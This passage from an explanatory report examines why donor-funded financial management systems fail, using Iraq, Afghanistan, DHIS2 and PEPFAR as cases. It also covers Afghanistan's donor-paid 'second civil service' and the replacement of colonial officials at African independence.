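The third step does most to control spending. If the hospital tries to order another $5,000 of fuel that quarter, the software blocks the order because only $4,000 is left. But if the clerk ordered the first $8,000 of fuel on paper and never entered it, the software still shows $12,000 and allows the second order. The hospital then owes $13,000 but has only $12,000. A few missing entries make every balance doubtful, so every office has to enter every transaction.

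The system also needs a paid licence or support contract, and somebody has to back up its servers and replace them every few years. Each office needs electricity and a connection to the centre. System administrators have to open accounts for new clerks, close the accounts of those who leave, and load new budget codes every year.

Piatti-Fünfkirchen and Hashim (2018), in *What We Can Learn from Tolstoy about FMIS*, use the opening of *Anna Karenina* to argue that a deficiency in any one of many factors can make a financial management information system (FMIS) project fail. Suppose a system has seven needs (a licence, servers, backups, power, a connection, administrators and clerks), and the government has a 90 percent chance of meeting each one in a given year. If the seven are independent, the government has about a 48 percent chance (0.9⁷) of meeting them all. In practice they tend to fail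 together, because a government that runs out of money stops paying for several at once, so the true figure is between 48 and 90 percent.

### How the systems usually fail

A typical failure starts with software designed abroad for offices where several officials approve each payment at their own screens. In the ministry that receives it, one director signs everything by hand. To meet the deadline, the contractor's staff enter the data and administer the system themselves. Local clerks keep their paper ledgers, partly because the power fails. When the two sets of books disagree, managers trust the paper, and any clerks who had been entering data stop when they see that nobody uses it. Then the contract ends, the people who know the passwords leave, and nobody can load the next year's budget codes.

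In *Failure, Success and Improvisation of Information Systems Projects in Developing Countries*, Heeks judges that most information systems in developing countries fail totally or partially, and he explains these failures by the gap between a system's design and the reality of its users. According to The Communication Initiative's summary of his model, gaps can occur in information, technology, processes, objectives and values, staffing and skills, management systems, and other resources. Designs that closely match current practice are the safest, but donors install systems to change that practice, so more ambitious systems run a greater risk. Heeks recommends letting local staff adapt the system as they go.

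In *The Origins of Failure*, Masiero objects that some systems disappoint people even though they seem to match their users' reality, and looks for what causes gaps between system and reality. Politics is one likely cause in a finance ministry. A director who profits from unrecorded payments would prefer software that leaves them unrecorded, but closing the gap that way would defeat the system's purpose.

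The World Bank's own evaluators have counted the results. The World Bank Independent Evaluation Group's *World Bank Support for Public Financial and Debt Management in IDA-Eligible Countries* compares projects from the fiscal years 2008 to 2017 with those of the previous 25 years:

| State of the system | Previous 25 years | 2008–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Fully or partially working | 38% | 32% |
| Working as a pilot or on a reduced scale | 46% | 50% |
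| Not installed or not working | 17% | 18% |

The failure rate among the later projects is 18 percent if pilots count as successes and 68 percent if they count as failures. The evaluators lean towards the higher figure, since a system that handles only a small part of the budget does little to control spending. They also expected the projects still open to do worse.

*Introducing Financial Management Information Systems in Developing Countries* (Khemani, 2008), a note on an IMF paper Khemani co-wrote, describes "serious delays and frequent failure" in introducing these systems. *Implementing integrated financial management information systems* (Combaz, 2015) also reports that these expensive systems have often disappointed, but finds the evidence on why too weak and contradictory to settle the question. Donors have kept funding them. *Financial Management Information Systems* (Dener, Watkins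 and Dorotinsky) counted 87 World Bank projects in 2011, and there are now about twice as many.

### The Iraqi system

SIGIR's *Efforts to Implement a Financial-Management Information System in Iraq* (2008) is an audit by the Special Inspector General for Iraq Reconstruction, an American watchdog. After the 2003 invasion, looters burned the finance ministry, and an American adviser found no computers there. The Coalition Provisional Authority, the American-led occupation government, wanted a nationwide system to oversee the budget, and USAID hired the consulting firm BearingPoint to build it. An IMF team advised against automating anything before a formal study of what users needed. The authority went ahead, and in August 2003 it approved a plan to have the system running by 1 January 2004.

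SIGIR's findings fit under all seven of Heeks's headings:

| Heading | What the design assumed | What Iraq had |
|---|---|---|
| Information | One summary report would do for each ministry | Managers who needed detailed breakdowns |
| Technology | Steady power and a satellite connection | Power cuts, and a connection that lapsed when the government did not pay the fees |
| Processes | A standard way of keeping accounts | Its own mix of cash and accrual accounting |
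| Objectives | A finance ministry that wanted the system | A finance ministry that did not commit itself |
| Staffing | Trained clerks who would stay | Many trained clerks who left the country |
| Management | Quick approval of new users | One or two people with access in each ministry |
| Other resources | A few months of work | A burned-out ministry in a worsening war |

Clerks had to enter payments one record at a time, and some ministries had thousands. The defence and interior ministries had separate systems that could not exchange data with the new one, so their staff typed everything twice.

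In May 2007 gunmen kidnapped BearingPoint's project leader and four of his guards from the finance ministry. The ministry did not encourage its staff to return to the data centre, the system stopped, and the American embassy suspended the project. Embassy officials told auditors that "nobody noticed" when the system was down for a month, according to SIGIR's *Interim Report on Efforts and Further Actions Needed* (2007). The ministry was still doing its accounts on the system that the new one was meant to replace.

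USAID objected that the system had worked well before the shutdown. It said that by August 2005 the 56 largest of the 182 planned sites already covered 85 percent of the budget. That may be true, but coverage means little if managers rely on other books. The old system was also useful because the government could go on paying people without the foreigners or their software.

The auditors could not fully calculate the cost, because USAID's contracts reported all of BearingPoint's work as a single item. They first estimated $38 million and later revised this to about $26 million. About $11.6 million of that went on security.

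In January 2008 the finance minister and USAID signed an agreement to restart the system. The USAID Office of Inspector General's *Audit of USAID/Iraq's Economic Governance II Program* (2009) found that more than a year later the system was behind schedule and still not fully working. It was a small part of a $223 million contract that listed 398 tasks. The inspectors examined 27 supposedly complete tasks and found adequate proof of completion for only one.

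The World Bank tried next, with a $41.5 million loan approved in December 2016, mainly for a new financial system. Ollero's *Modernization of PFM Systems* evaluates the project, which aimed to have 600 proficient users by 2021 and had none when it closed in 2024. The first tender failed because bidders sent marketing material that did not answer the technical requirements, and the second was cancelled. By then the estimated cost had reached $122 million, or about $77,000 for each of 1,582 offices, and the Bank and the government cancelled most of the loan. The American system was planned for only 182 sites, so it might never have reached most of the offices that spend money, although the two projects may have counted offices differently.

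One part of the loan did produce a working database. In Iraq's Kurdistan region, three ministries registered all their investment projects that had started in 2022, against a target of 30 percent. Staff used the database, but it was form without function, because none of those projects had gone through the new procedure for appraising and choosing projects.

### Afghan systems under the Taliban

Afghanistan acquired three main systems with foreign help: AFMIS for the treasury's payments and accounts, SIGTAS for taxes, and ASYCUDA, made by the UN's trade and development body, for customs. The World Bank's *Project Paper on a Proposed Afghanistan Reconstruction Trust Fund (ARTF) Additional Financing* (2016) calls AFMIS a "recognized success story". That is a funder's judgement, but it fits Blum and Rogger's account of the treasury's progress.

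The Bank had been training treasury staff since 2002 through on-the-job practice, mentoring and internships, and later helped pay for their education. In 2016, donors were still paying to develop AFMIS, so nobody had tested whether the Afghan state could keep it running alone. This was tested only when the Taliban returned in August 2021, the foreign advisers left and the aid stopped.

Venner (2023), in *The legacy of technical assistance in Afghanistan*, found the finance ministry still promoting all three systems online, with information about taxpayer numbers and SIGTAS and videos about ASYCUDA and AFMIS. The ministry had also started preparing the next budget with a seminar for government departments, as the previous government had done. Many of the men whom foreigners had trained still had their jobs, but none of the women did.

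Venner, who advised the Afghan government from 2003 to 2007, warns that the systems may not work as well as slick announcements suggest. Some members of the public replied to the ministry's posts with complaints about access to the tax and customs systems and about late salaries. Later evidence is indirect. The World Bank's monthly bulletins on the Afghan economy have continued to report customs and tax receipts, so officials are still adding them up, but they could be using a spreadsheet as easily as SIGTAS.

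If the systems did survive, the most likely reason is the Taliban's need for money. Donors had provided 75 percent of the government's funds, and after they left, the government had to rely on taxes and customs duty. The Taliban kept what helped them collect revenue and largely stopped publishing economic and financial reports. Iraq's finance ministry, by contrast, had oil revenue and an old system that worked, and an American contractor wanted the new system more than the ministry did.

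### DHIS2: software for local upkeep

DHIS2 is a free, open-source system for health statistics that more than 70 countries use. South African and Norwegian researchers developed its forerunner in the 1990s, when South Africa was merging the separate health services of apartheid. The University of Oslo still leads its development.

A nurse counts the month's malaria cases in the clinic's paper register and sends the total to the district, where a clerk types it into a web page. The software adds up the districts' totals and draws the charts. If the ministry wants to track a new disease, its own staff can add a question to the form without writing code. Regional groups in Africa and Asia train administrators and help them with servers, so a ministry with a technical problem can often get help nearby.

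This design deals with several of Heeks's gaps, but health statistics are also easier to keep than government accounts. A chart is still usable without one malaria total, whereas a single missing payment makes an account's balance wrong. The wide use of DHIS2 is therefore weak evidence that open-source software would have saved Iraq's system. A free licence meets only one of the seven needs, and donors still pay for servers and connections in many countries and for much of the work in Oslo.

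### American health data after January 2025

When the American government froze foreign aid in January 2025, it also shut off the data systems of PEPFAR, its programme against HIV. The main system ran on DHIS2, software that anyone may copy, but the Americans controlled access to the system, so staff abroad lost access to their data within days. Health ministries that ran DHIS2 themselves kept control of their systems. But American projects had paid many of the clerks who entered HIV data in African clinics, and when those clerks lost their jobs, some clinics had working software but too few people to enter data.

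The Demographic and Health Surveys were more fragile. Since 1984 this American programme had helped more than 90 countries interview households about births, deaths and health care. National statistics offices did the fieldwork, while an American contractor helped design the samples and process the answers. USAID ended the programme in February 2025, leaving surveys in many countries unfinished. The Gates Foundation later paid to complete some of them.

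In countries that register few births and deaths, household surveys are often the best source on how many children die. DHIS2 cannot replace them, because it counts only the people who come to a clinic. Statistics offices find it hard to learn to run these surveys, since a country usually conducts one about every five years and the people who worked on the last one may have left. An office that wants to take over sampling and data processing would need smaller surveys in between to practise on.

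### Before anyone installs anything

A ministry should settle who holds the administrator passwords before it signs a contract. At least two civil servants need them, and the contractor should not get its final payment until one of those civil servants has restored the whole system without help, from a backup onto a spare machine. The ministry also needs its own copy of the data and the right to read it with other software. Otherwise, whoever controls the server can cut the ministry off from its records, as happened to users of PEPFAR's data systems.

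Someone must also pay for upkeep after the project ends, typically after five years. Judging by World Bank figures, the financial systems in its projects cost about $7.5 million each. If upkeep costs 15 percent of that a year, which is only an assumption, the annual bill is about $1.1 million, enough to pay 470 clerks $200 a month. A finance minister may reasonably prefer to pay the clerks. It is better to find this out before installation, when the ministry can still choose a smaller system, such as one for the treasury alone.

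Finally, a ministry should check whether the office could work on paper for a month, which it can try for a few days each year. Clerks need blank forms, a recent printout of balances and enough practice to use them, and somebody has to enter the month's payments afterwards. Iraq's finance ministry would have passed this test easily, because it had never stopped using its old system. A ministry should therefore also ask whether anyone complained while the computers were off. If nobody did, it should find out which books its managers are using.

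## Afghanistan's ministries and their donor-paid second civil service

Between 2002 and 2021, donors in Afghanistan used almost all the approaches described so far within one government. They hired skilled Afghans, topped up the pay of officials who stayed, ran projects both through the government's budget and outside it, contracted out the clinics and installed the treasury's software. Foreigners seldom held posts with signing power, unlike in Solomon Islands and Liberia. Most of the people donors paid to do the ministries' work were Afghans, and so many of them held senior positions that they became known as the "second civil service".

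### Ministries in 2002

The Taliban government fell in late 2001 after an American-led invasion. SIGAR's *Actions Needed to Mitigate Inconsistencies in and Lack of Safeguards* (2010), the audit of American salary support, cites an international assessment of the ministries made a few weeks later. According to the assessment, the ministries lacked basic equipment and had few qualified staff, whom the state had paid irregularly or not at all. The worst shortages were expected in planning, policy and budgeting.

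The government then grew quickly, but mostly in its schools. The World Bank's *Tackling Afghanistan's Government HRM and Institutional Reforms* (2018) counts about 200,000 civil servants outside the security forces in 2002 and 398,863 in 2016. Teachers made up 82 percent of the increase, so the rest of the civil service gained only about 36,000 people in fourteen years. Many civil servants had little schooling. In the agriculture ministry, 42 percent had only a primary education. Politicians bargained over senior appointments, and insurgent attacks kept officials out of large parts of the country.

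Donors also paid much of the ordinary wage bill. Between 2002 and March 2010 the Afghanistan Reconstruction Trust Fund spent more than $1.3 billion on the salaries of about 250,000 regular civil servants. Unlike staff in the second civil service, they held posts on the government's official staff list, worked under Afghan civil service law and received Afghan rates of pay.

### Two staffs in one office

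Suppose a donor gives the agriculture ministry $20 million to repair canals and wants the first tenders issued within three months. The ministry's procurement clerk earns $120 a month and has never written a tender to the donor's rules. To replace him, the ministry would have to hold a competition, and no experienced buyer would accept the salary. So the project hires a specialist on a one-year contract at $1,500 a month and gives her a desk in the ministry. She does the tenders well, and soon the minister is sending her the rest of the ministry's purchasing while the clerk does the filing. The government doesn't put her post on its staff list because it has never paid for it.

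Once a donor paid for a post, the government had a reason to leave it out of the budget, which gave the donor a reason to keep paying. In 2006 the Asia Foundation, an American non-profit organisation, asked USAID for more money for the office of the president's chief of staff because the national budget did not fund some of the office's critical posts. The budget left these posts out because outsiders were already paying for them. Another donor reviewed the 70 posts it supported in one government office and found that the office needed only 30. The government had little reason to cut the other 40 while they cost it nothing.

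By 2010 some offices depended almost completely on such staff, according to SIGAR:

| Office | Staff paid by donors in 2010 |
|---|---|
| Finance ministry, Budget Department | 70 of 105, all paid by the UN Development Programme |
| Finance ministry, Aid Management Directorate | Everyone, with only 55 percent of posts filled |
| Health ministry, unit that contracts out the clinics | Everyone |
| Government Media Information Center | All 71, only one of them in a post on the staff list |
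| High Office of Oversight, the anti-corruption body | A tenth of the staff paid by USAID, among them heads of departments |

A World Bank official told the auditors that a tier of foreign-paid staff ran the government and that regular civil servants were largely marginalised. A DFID official credited the finance ministry's good marks in a British assessment of financial risk to its advisers, but warned that the ministry would be severely weakened if donors stopped paying them.

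USAID announced that it would stop paying salaries at the High Office of Oversight in March 2010, and six of the ten advisers acting as department heads left soon afterwards. President Karzai's office planned to pay its staff about half of what USAID had been paying them, but its senior officials still feared that people would leave.

Karzai partly blamed the donors' high salaries for the growth of corruption. His claim is hard to test, but the lack of records made abuse easy. One senior official in his office moved to a ministry that USAID's programme did not cover and kept his $5,000 monthly supplement. An American who worked with the National Security Council did not know that USAID was paying some of the council's employees until a contractor raised concerns.

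### Attempts to bring the two together

The government and its donors tried for fifteen years to close the gap. In 2004 they began Priority Reform and Restructuring, which let a department pay its staff much more for a fixed period if it reorganised and chose them on merit. Departments qualified by showing that they had reorganised, which gave them a reason to do so only on paper. *Effectiveness of Development Assistance in Afghanistan* (Joya and Payenda 2021) quotes an earlier World Bank study that found the restructuring was often only "pro forma" and that departments frequently ignored the rule on merit.

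The 2008 pay and grading reform covered the whole civil service. It introduced job descriptions for hundreds of thousands of posts, tied pay to the post instead of length of service, and raised monthly pay from about $40–200 to $100–650. This attracted some new people, but most departments kept much the same structure and staff. Joya and Payenda report that the United States and Britain gave the reform little political support because they were preoccupied with the war.

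Other programmes, including the World Bank's Management Capacity Program, placed qualified Afghans, some of them from abroad, in government posts at special pay rates. A USAID programme offered advisers two or three times as much as the Bank's did, so donors were competing for staff even in programmes meant to strengthen the same civil service.

The most ambitious attempt was the Capacity Building for Results facility. The World Bank argued in its *Emergency Project Paper on a Proposed ARTF Grant* (2011) that foreign troops would soon leave, that donors would then cut their projects, and that the government would lose the projects' staff unless it could hire them. The Bank proposed $350 million to put about 2,400 managers and specialists into civil service posts on fixed-term contracts. Ministries would submit competing reform plans, and those with the best plans would get the most money.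 The facility was to run for five years, although the Bank noted that even fast-moving countries had needed twenty for basic reforms of their bureaucracies.

According to Joya and Payenda, the facility's budget was $72 million, about a fifth of what the World Bank had proposed. The finance ministry and the civil service commission ran it jointly, and a World Bank review blamed their rivalry for poor results. The president's office made hiring harder by suspending civil service recruitment in 2014 and moving responsibility for the top two grades from the commission to the ministries in 2015. The closing assessment in the World Bank's *Afghanistan* rated the facility's outcome "moderately unsatisfactory".

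Even if the facility had worked as planned, it would have moved specialists onto the government's staff list while the trust fund kept paying them. The Afghan treasury would have had to find the money to pay them once the fund closed.

In 2016 the finance ministry issued a common pay scale for Afghan advisers, which donors had promised in 2010 to discuss, and most donors adopted it for most of their projects. The scale should have given advisers less financial reason to move from one donor to another, but it did little for the civil servants working beside them. In 2018 the World Bank found that advisers on donor contracts earned 6 to 16 times as much as civil servants in comparable grades, and that the public sector still used more than ten pay scales.

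### The audit of 2017

SIGAR's *Salary Support* (2017) followed up on the ten recommendations in its 2010 audit. The US embassy initially accepted all ten, but by December 2012 it had changed its mind about four, including the common pay scale, because it feared that lower American salaries would send its projects' staff to donors who paid more. The 2017 report found that the State Department had still not fully carried out eight of the ten. USAID no longer paid supplements to government employees directly, so only seven still applied to it, and it had not fully carried out five of those.

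Both agencies adopted the common scale, but they had not agreed with other donors on principles for passing the salaries on to the Afghan government, or even on a definition of "salary support". USAID officials said they had an informal understanding of what the terms meant, but most of the mission's staff changed every year. Nobody had yet formed the committee that was supposed to collect data on advisers under the new scale. The agencies also disagreed about whether their joint working group on salaries still existed.

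Some employees kept their jobs after the State Department stopped contributing to their salaries. It paid part of the wages of staff at drug treatment centres until December 2016, and stopped because the health ministry had received enough money from the Afghan government to pay the centres' clinical staff itself.

In 2018 the World Bank counted 20,141 contract staff and advisers whom the government employed with money in its own budget, most of it from donors. It estimated that donors paid another 8,000 directly. About two-thirds of civil servants worked for the education ministry, which left roughly 136,000 in the rest of the government. That is about one contract worker or adviser for every five civil servants outside education, or somewhat fewer because some advisers worked in education. The 2018 figures can't be compared with the finance ministry's count of 6,647 in 2010, which was incomplete.

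The Bank also surveyed the largest donor-funded ministries in 2013. Advisers paid through the budget were 4 percent of the staff there and took almost 20 percent of the combined wage bill. The other 96 percent of the staff shared about 80 percent, so the average adviser cost about

(20 ÷ 4) ÷ (80 ÷ 96) = 6

times as much as the average civil servant. This is the bottom of the range that the Bank gives for comparable grades. One would expect a higher figure, since advisers mostly did senior work, but the 2013 list may have included many drivers and guards, as the one in 2010 did.

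### What the ministries could do

The best defence of the arrangement is that the ministries worked. In 2002 the government could hardly pay its staff. A decade later it was preparing budgets, paying teachers in every province and overseeing contracts for clinics. Drawing on an evaluation of World Bank support from 2002 to 2011, Wescott describes a relatively strong system of public financial management and better budgeting and spending in the ministries, although procurement remained weak. Joya and Payenda add that revenue and government spending rose over the two decades.

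By 2020 regular staff were also taking back some of the work. The finance ministry and the civil service commission were each running a large project without a separate project unit, and an education ministry official managed the day-to-day work of that ministry's main schools project. The health ministry's own departments were more involved in choosing and supervising the NGOs that ran clinics. Joya and Payenda are well informed but not detached. Joya had co-written World Bank studies of the economy, and Payenda became finance minister in 2021.

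The World Bank's *Afghanistan* (2023) later rated the finance ministry's project "moderately unsatisfactory", the same mark as the Capacity Building for Results facility. Since the government fell before the project was due to end, the mark may reflect the collapse more than the ministry's management.

Many Afghans gained skills, but the state often could not keep them. The World Bank found that training had concentrated on advisers with donor contracts and that ordinary civil servants had no comprehensive programme. It also found that much of the investment was lost because short contracts led people to move on. There was a similar problem with auditing. The trust fund's donors relied on outside monitors to check how the government spent their money. Joya and Payenda say this drew attention and resources away from the government's internal auditors, who still could not do their job properly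 after years of support.

Better services did little to improve the government's standing. A programme of grants to villages had about 1,000 contract staff in Kabul and the provinces in its third phase. A randomised trial found that the programme improved villagers' opinion of the government while it was running, but the effect weakened considerably after it ended. Afghanistan's corruption scores hardly changed in twenty years.

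Nobody can know whether fewer advisers on lower pay would have done as well, because the donors never tried it. Without the advisers, the Budget Department in 2002 would probably have had about 35 ordinary officials and many vacant posts. But the treasury's progress under its own civil servants suggests that the Budget Department could have done the same with a different approach.

### August 2021

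Ashraf Ghani, who co-wrote *Closing the Sovereignty Gap*, became president in 2014 and fled the country on 15 August 2021 as the Taliban entered Kabul. Donors stopped their aid almost at once. They had supplied 75 percent of the government's funds by Venner's figure, and had paid for about two-thirds of public spending according to Joya and Payenda, who wrote seven months before the collapse. By either figure, the government could not have paid for itself, though Ghani had hoped to make it self-reliant.

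The US Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction (SIGAR), which closed in January 2026, published its *Final Report* in 2025. Congress had appropriated about $144.7 billion for reconstruction from 2002 to mid-2021, nearly $90 billion of it for Afghan security forces. SIGAR concluded that the United States had set unrealistic deadlines that rewarded fast spending, had understood too little about Afghan politics and society, and had "built institutions and created infrastructure that could not be sustained". Several former officials told SIGAR that success may never have been possible.

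SIGAR measured the effort against its stated goals of stability and democracy, and the effort plainly failed to meet them. But much of SIGAR's explanation has nothing to do with whether clerks could do their work. SIGAR blames American alliances with corrupt and abusive strongmen, who drove people towards the insurgency, and an army that could not hold out without American forces. A better Budget Department would not have kept the army fighting, and the army's defeat does not show that the customs service had learned nothing.

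A political defeat ended donor funding, and without it the Afghan state could not pay for what it had been doing. Any office that depended on donor money faced the same problem, however skilled its staff.

### Offices under the Taliban

The Taliban kept the government offices that helped them collect revenue, much as they had kept the finance ministry's software. But they dismissed the parliament, closed the Human Rights Commission and ended independent oversight of the civil service.

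Clerics, many without relevant experience, took charge of the ministries, above the trained men who had stayed. Venner found that in January 2023 the finance ministry was reporting revenue by province, announcing the arrest of customs staff for taking bribes, advertising for tenders and training recruits. Venner cites research by the Afghanistan Analysts Network suggesting that tax collection was systematic and appeared far less corrupt than under the republic. The World Bank's bulletins put revenue for the year to March 2023 at about 194 billion afghanis, a little over $2 billion. That is close to what the republic collected in its last years, although the economy had since shrunk sharply.

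The trained staff explain only part of the Taliban's success in collecting tax. The Taliban controlled every border crossing after August 2021, while the republic had competed for customs duty with insurgents, militias and its own corrupt officers. A government with no rivals and severe punishments might collect more tax even with less capable staff.

The new government also discarded much of the capacity it had inherited. Women had made up about 22 percent of the civil service and 7 percent of its senior ranks. The Taliban kept some of them on as teachers of young girls and as health workers but sent most of the others home. In June 2024 the government set the pay of women it had barred from working at 5,000 afghanis a month, about $70. In spring 2025 Afghan media reported that the Taliban's leader had ordered government posts cut by about a fifth, so some of the men who stayed in 2021 may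 since have lost their jobs.

Venner asks whether donors should be pleased that their systems have lasted or dismayed that they may be propping up an abhorrent regime. Both reactions are reasonable, because donors who build a state's capacity to collect tax cannot choose who will later control it.

### The drain argument in Afghanistan

The first premise of the drain argument is that jobs outside the state pay better, and the evidence for this is as strong in Afghanistan as anywhere. The pay gap was still very large in 2018, after two pay reforms and the introduction of a common pay scale.

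It is much less clear that the pay drew skilled officials out of government. The ministries had few to lose in 2002. Some of the people who joined the second civil service came back from abroad, and might have stayed there if the government had offered them only $200 a month. Officials did apply for donors' jobs, but nobody counted how many left. The Bank's wording, that donors kept talented staff "beyond the reach of the public sector", fits the evidence better than the idea of a drain does. The state mostly failed to gain people, much as Haiti's health ministry did not get the chance to run clinics.

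The Afghan case supports the claim that local offices learn less when others do their work, although the advisers here were Afghans in Afghan ministries. The country gained skills, and in a sense the offices did too, but the permanent staff often did not. In the Budget Department and in internal audit, donors supplied the work and the regular officials remained weak. The treasury's officials, who did the work themselves, improved.

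Afghanistan gives less support to the idea that money and records end up outside the state. Almost all American salary payments bypassed the Afghan budget before 2010, but the finance ministry held the treasury's accounts, and a growing share of aid went through them. The list of staff stayed outside the state, so an office could keep its books on a government server and still have no government posts for the people who understood them.

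The last step, in which people leave when the outsiders do, happened at the anti-corruption office in 2010 and earlier among the education ministry's 490 recipients. It happened only partly in 2021. Foreign experts and many senior Afghans left, but many trained men stayed, perhaps because the better-paid jobs in other donors' projects, which they could have moved to in 2010, had mostly gone too. It is not known how many of the roughly 28,000 advisers of 2018 kept working for the government, and the Taliban's ministries publish too little to show it.

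## Replacing foreign officials with local ones: African states at independence

In Afghanistan foreigners mostly advised or paid the people who ran the ministries. In colonial Africa they held the senior posts themselves, in most places for more than half a century, and then gave them up over a few years or, in some countries, a few weeks. Colonial rule is the longest record of outsiders doing a state's senior work. Localisation, the replacement of foreign post-holders with nationals, was called Africanization in Africa.

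### Colonial offices and aid missions

Colonial administrations most resemble aid missions at the handover. Like the foreign officials in Solomon Islands, a Belgian territorial administrator held a post with legal powers and had local clerks under him. When he went home, someone had to take over his signing authority and his files, and know how he had used them.

The experience of African states at independence is much weaker as evidence of what aid missions do to local capacity. Colonial officials answered to a foreign government that for a long time did not intend to leave. After the Second World War, the architects of Belgian policy expected the Congo to become independent in 1985, according to Tödt's *Centrifugal forces of decolonization (1957–1960)* (2021). Colonial governments also kept Africans out on purpose. Until 1959 the Belgian Congo had a lower branch of the civil service for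 Africans and a higher one open only to nationals of Belgium and Luxembourg, and Belgian law did not count the Congolese as nationals. Aid agencies hire local officials away or do their work for them, but they do not bar them from promotion.

### Congo, 1960

According to a widely repeated count, given on the website Global Black History, three Congolese and 4,872 Belgians held posts in the top three grades of the Congo's civil service in 1959, though other versions give slightly different numbers of Belgians. Belgium had announced the Africanization of senior posts that January, after riots in the capital, Léopoldville, and by the end of August 742 Africans had moved into jobs previously reserved for Europeans. Few of these jobs were near the top, and in Katanga, the mining province, the promoted men were mostly agricultural and health officers.

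Rajeshwar Dayal, the Indian diplomat who headed the UN operation in the Congo, reported that the country had 17 university graduates at independence and no doctors or engineers (Dayal (1960), in *First Progress Report to the Secretary-General*). Herbert Weiss, a political scientist who was in the Congo at the time, calls the usual version of this story, with 16 graduates, very misleading. About 3,000 Congolese had attended Catholic seminaries, and he rates the education they received above an average American bachelor's degree (Weiss (2012), in *The Congo's Independence Struggle Viewed Fifty Years Later*). But the Church forbade its more than 500 Congolese priests to take administrative posts, and former seminarians in government service had risen only to junior jobs. If Weiss is right, the Congo had far more educated people than the number of graduates suggests, but they lacked practice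 in running an office.

In January 1960 Belgian and Congolese politicians met in Brussels to negotiate independence. Belgium wanted to keep the ministries of finance, defence and foreign affairs. The Congolese proposed instead that Belgian officials who stayed should become advisers and technicians and take Congolese nationality, according to Belgium's AfricaMuseum. The conference set independence for 30 June. A one-year course to train 150 African territorial officers was due to finish at the start of 1961, six months after independence.

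The Congolese army mutinied within days of independence. No Congolese soldier could rise above warrant officer, and Leloup (2015), in *Maintenir une hiérarchie des races ?*, calls the absence of African officers the main cause of the mutiny. Some soldiers attacked Europeans, Belgium sent in troops without the Congolese government's consent, and most Belgian officials fled within weeks. Junior staff promoted themselves into the empty posts. By September fewer than 50 of the country's 400 hospitals had a doctor, and tax revenue in August was about a third of the monthly average for the first half of the year.

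The UN sent civilians as well as soldiers. World Health Organization staff arrived within two days of the request for help and kept the water supply going. Other specialists ran the telephones and reopened the port of Matadi. Five foreign meteorologists provided all the country's weather forecasting for aircraft, and a helicopter flew across the river to Brazzaville each day to fetch their maps. According to the United Nations' *Dag Hammarskjöld Commemoration* (2001), some 2,000 experts worked in the programme at its peak in 1963–64.

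In Dayal's account, telephones, airports and water needed only technicians, whom the UN could supply, while import controls, a new central bank and tax collection also needed government approval. UN advisers drafted the rules, but on 5 September the president and the prime minister each declared the other dismissed, and most of the rules were not put into effect. Dayal was not neutral, since the prime minister, Patrice Lumumba, was accusing the UN of interference. But the pattern is plausible, and it implies that even a full set of trained Congolese officials would have had trouble getting decisions from the government that summer.

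Training in the Congo began quickly by the standards of later missions. The United Nations (1961) reported that a National School of Law and Administration for judges and senior civil servants opened in February 1961, with $228,000 from the Ford Foundation for its staff. But the UN's senior health consultant thought the country would need some 22 years to train enough doctors for even a reduced service.

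### Guinea and Mozambique

In September 1958 France asked its African territories to vote on a new constitution that would keep them tied to Paris. Only Guinea voted no. It became independent within days, and France ordered its officials, teachers, doctors and engineers home. Several thousand left in about two months, and only around 150 chose to stay. Some took files and telephones, and many accounts describe others destroying what they could not carry. Secondary schools, courts, hospitals and technical departments lost most of their senior staff.

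Guinea's government kept going after the French officials left. Africans had run some of its ministries since 1957, under a French reform that gave the territories elected governments. President Sékou Touré's party had branches in the villages that could pass on orders and collect money, and sympathisers came from France, other African territories and the Soviet bloc to fill posts. Services were poor, and Touré's repression later drove out a large part of the educated population, including many officials.

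In Mozambique about 200,000 Portuguese, most of the settler population, left in the two years or so around independence in June 1975. They had held even lower-level skilled jobs, such as driving trains and keeping shops. Losing the rural shopkeepers did particular damage because they had bought crops from peasants and sold them cloth and tools, so many farmers had nobody to sell to. The number of doctors fell from several hundred to fewer than a hundred. Some settlers wrecked machinery or slaughtered cattle before leaving. The new government, run by the liberation movement Frelimo, increased the departures by nationalising private schools, clinics and rented housing and expelling people it distrusted.

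Frelimo brought in foreign volunteers and sent secondary-school pupils to teach other children. It also ran a mass vaccination campaign that reached most of the country. But Renamo, a rebel force that Rhodesia's intelligence service had created and South Africa later supported, attacked clinics and schools until 1992.

### Planned Africanization in Ghana, Nigeria and Tanzania

Britain's larger colonies had more time. In the Gold Coast, which became Ghana in 1957, Africans held roughly one in seven senior posts in 1949 and more than half by independence. A commissioner was responsible for finding African candidates, and scholarships funded their training. The colony had elected African ministers from 1951, with British officials still working under them, so politicians and new administrators could learn their jobs alongside experienced staff.

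In northern Nigeria, which had far fewer graduates than the south, the Institute of Administration at Zaria trained experienced clerks and teachers as assistant district officers in short courses. Northern politicians took localisation to mean appointing northerners. In the meantime, they preferred British officers on contract, who would go home, to southern Nigerians, who were better qualified but might stay for good.

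Governments also had to persuade foreign officials to stay long enough. Britain's career officials in these colonies could retire with a lump sum as compensation for their lost careers, paid mostly by the new government. The sum rose with age and service until about forty, then fell, so an experienced official of that age could lose money by staying. Many in Nigeria took the payment and left. Under new terms in 1958, an official could draw most of the money at once, keep the rest at its highest value and remain in his post. The way payments to departing staff are calculated can affect who leaves first.

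Around 1960, Africans held less than a third of middle and senior government posts in Kenya and Tanganyika (which united with Zanzibar in 1964 to form Tanzania), according to Simson (2017), in *The rise and fall of Africa's bureaucratic bourgeoisie*. Britain expanded secondary and higher education to produce replacements for foreign officials only near the end of colonial rule, and did so hurriedly. Many British officials left Tanganyika earlier than its government had hoped, and a commission on Africanization sped up promotions in 1962.

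### Salaries from the colonial scale

The new officials inherited their predecessors' pay as well as their posts. British East Africa abolished separate pay scales for each race in 1954, which put educated Africans on a scale based on wages in Britain (Simson 2016, *Public Sector Pay and Income Inequality in Kenya and Tanzania, 1960*). Paying an African less than the European he replaced would have been hard to defend. But the scale had little to do with what a poor country could afford, and governments kept it after independence instead of designing a new one.

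At first, the state was the best employer for most graduates, which worked against internal brain drain. Bennell (1982), in *The Colonial Legacy of Salary Structures in Anglophone Africa*, calculated that the public service provided more than 70 percent of modern-sector jobs in Ghana and Tanzania and over 40 percent in Kenya. Critics such as the anti-colonial writer Frantz Fanon saw the officials as a new privileged class. Simson finds that officials made up a considerable part of the richest 1 percent at independence but a smaller part of the comfortable middle than the critics assumed. In Tanzania, they headed about a quarter of the households in the top tenth by income in 1969.

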